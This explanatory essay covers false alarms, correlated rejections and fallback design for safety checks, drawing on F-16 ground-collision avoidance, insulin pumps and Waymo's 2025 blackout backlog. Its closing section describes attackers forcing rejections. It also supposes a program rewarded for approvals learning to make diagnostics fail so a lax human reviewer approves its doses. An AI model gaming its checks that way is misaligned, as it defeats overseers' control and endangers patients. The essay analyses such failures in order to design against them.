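The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system defined needless, or nuisance, activations unusually carefully. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they felt they had to, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From these results, the designers concluded that an activation is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground, because an aware pilot would already have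 pulled up. An activation can therefore be a nuisance even when the aircraft is heading for the ground, if it comes too early.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. These are justified activations. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require the number of needless activations and either the number of flying hours or the number of approaches to the ground in which the system correctly did nothing.

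Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch off the system, Auto-GCAS. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found less cause for concern. In interviews, Air Force F-16 pilots said that activations had not harmed the system's reputation, and they tended to blame faults on hardware. These findings may partly reflect how hard the designers worked to avoid false alarms, and they do not show that pilots would tolerate a 5% rate.

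Hybrid closed-loop insulin pumps are closer to the running example. They adjust background insulin automatically from sensor readings, but the wearer still enters meals. When readings are missing or implausible, some pumps leave automatic mode and return to a preset rate until the wearer deals with the problem. People who stopped using automatic mode on early pumps gave frequent exits and alarms among their reasons.

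Exit rates can be misleading when the users with the most exits give up. Suppose 30 of 100 users have ten exits a week and the other 70 have two, an average of 4.4. If the 30 give up, the average among the remaining users falls to 2, although the pump has not improved. Developers who measure rejection only among current users could mistake a similar drop for an improvement, so they should track everyone who started.

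Some language-model services pass requests that a safety classifier has flagged to another model instead of refusing them. The user still gets an answer, so the fallback causes little disruption and a false alarm is hard to notice. A count of these hand-overs would measure how often the classifier fired on that service's traffic, but it would not show how many of the flagged requests were harmless or whether a posterior was accurate.

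No one appears to have measured the rejection rate for a general-purpose agent guarded by posterior diagnostics, so the 5% and 90% used above are assumptions. Developers could measure the total rate by running the diagnostics for several weeks without letting them block anything, as long as another safeguard controls the agent's actions. They would also need to run slower inference on a sample of queries to tell false alarms from justified rejections.

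### When rejections come together

An average rejection rate also doesn't show whether rejections happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 people each send the insulin program one query an evening, and a nurse can handle 60 rejected queries an evening. If each query has an independent 5% chance of rejection, about 50 people need her each evening, and she can usually help them all. Now suppose instead that a faulty sensor update makes everyone's readings look unusual on one evening in 20, so the program rejects all 1,000 queries that evening and none on the others. The average is still 5%, but 940 people get no answer on the bad evening.

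A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a surge in requests for confirmation from Waymo's driverless taxis. The cut affected nearly a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

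Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that it had detected dark traffic signals from about noon, without notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, and replies took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of 1.9 per vehicle. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

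These figures do not give a false-alarm rate. Some of the 1,593 stops were unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in traffic. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says that determining whether help was necessary can require an expert review of the stop. A car that drove on after a remote worker's confirmation may have been right to wait. The filing also does not give the total number of requests, so the share of dark signals at which cars asked for help is unknown.

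City officials described more serious effects than the company did. At a regulatory conference in January 2026, a Waymo representative said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a March hearing, states that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which is consistent with the filing's figure of just under 4% of stops. The summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but only 829 were in the area, so it probably counts each stop as a separate car.

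The surge also kept emergency services from quickly reaching Waymo's staff. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency workers waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The cars behaved roughly as designed, but hundreds of them depended on the same small group of people.

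Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has per car, but an invented example shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars share five workers, and each request takes 30 seconds, so the workers can answer ten requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks once every four hours, which makes about three requests a minute, and the cars hardly wait.

During a power cut, each car sends a request after an average of 25 minutes of driving. At first the 800 cars send 32 requests a minute, more than three times the 10 that the workers can handle. About 180 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and about 500 after an hour. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 250 cars are still moving, because they send just 10 requests a minute. The other 550 wait about 55 minutes each. It would take at least 16 workers to keep up.

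Staffing for the worst day is expensive, but a system can also stop taking on new tasks when requests begin to rise. Waymo did this by suspending its service about 55 minutes after the surge became clear. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals so that it can react sooner. An agent guarded by posterior diagnostics would need a similar alert, because a bad software update or faulty data source can trigger the same diagnostic everywhere. It would also need a fallback that stays safe until someone answers, since waiting in a traffic lane, for example, may not be safe for long.

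### Pressure to loosen the threshold

Operators see every false alarm but rarely learn about a missed failure. With the numbers used at the start, running slow inference on 100 rejected queries would reveal about 85 false alarms and estimate the true share of false alarms among rejections to within about seven percentage points. Running it on 1,000 accepted queries would find only about one missed failure. Operators can therefore gather plenty of evidence that the threshold is too strict with little computation, but they may not get evidence that it is too loose until someone gets hurt.

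Waymo responded to the power cut with better information for its cars and less caution. It wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. The company can now mark a region as without power, which helps cars there interpret a dark signal and reduces their requests. At the March hearing, a product director said the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals was one cause of the trouble, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

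Giving the cars data about a power cut can reduce false alarms without increasing missed failures, because the cars previously lacked that evidence. Lowering the confidence they need to cross on the same evidence would increase both safe and unsafe crossings. Requests would fall either way, so a drop in requests can't show which change the company made. Finding out would require comparing how often cars cross dangerously before and after the change.

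The F-16 designers let pilots choose between a "norm" mode, with safety margins for most flying, and a "min" mode, with smaller margins for flying close to the ground, where the usual ones would cause needless activations. Pilots can also switch the system off, which Hobbs and colleagues say helped to win their trust. The designers ranked collision prevention third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. This order makes sense because pilots may switch off a system that interferes, and it then can't prevent collisions.

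People can weaken a check without changing its settings. A nurse who finds that 85% of rejected doses are fine may start approving them without looking. If she does this for four out of five rejected doses, she and the check together stop only 18% of the wrong posteriors, down from 90%, even if she catches every error in the doses she reviews. The number of recorded rejections would stay the same.

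Developers should therefore treat a looser threshold as a new system. In the bell-curve example, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% raised the selective risk from about 0.1% to almost 0.4%, so a test certificate for the old threshold would no longer apply. Developers can repeat the test on fresh held-out cases before the change takes effect. They can also add some queries with known faults to the nurse's work to measure how often she still catches the faults.

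### Inputs that force rejection

Someone can also trigger the fallback on purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They only had to create a situation in which the software would keep the car stopped, and could do so without understanding the software or causing it to make any particular inference.

Forcing a rejection is usually easier than getting a harmful action accepted. An attacker who wants a dangerous dose accepted needs readings that produce a low harm estimate and pass every diagnostic, while one who wants a safe dose blocked only needs readings that fail one. Adding diagnostics therefore makes the first attack harder but the second easier. A system's owner can abuse rejection in the same way, as in Rabanser's example of a model trained to report low confidence for chosen groups of people.

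If staying in the fallback for long is harmful, an attacker may only need to keep triggering rejections. For example, interference with a glucose sensor could keep a pump from giving insulin for twelve hours when its designers judged only a one-hour suspension to be safe. The designers need a further fallback for long interruptions and an alarm that doesn't depend on the sensor. Limiting the number of rejections wouldn't solve the problem, because the system would then have to accept suspect queries.

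An attacker could also flood the people who handle rejected queries. If the nurse can review 60 doses an evening, someone generates 600 strange requests, and she picks requests at random, a patient with a real problem has about a one in ten chance of reaching her. Limiting requests from each account would help, and so would reserving some of her time for patients she already knows.

The program that proposes actions might also force rejections if the fallback is less strict than the normal route. Suppose a dose has an estimated harm probability of 3%. The system refuses the dose if the diagnostics are good, but if they are bad it asks the nurse, who approves four out of five doses without looking. A program rewarded for getting doses approved could learn to propose them in ways that make the diagnostics fail. The system could remove this incentive by letting the nurse choose only doses below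 a fixed, independently tested limit, whatever the program proposed.
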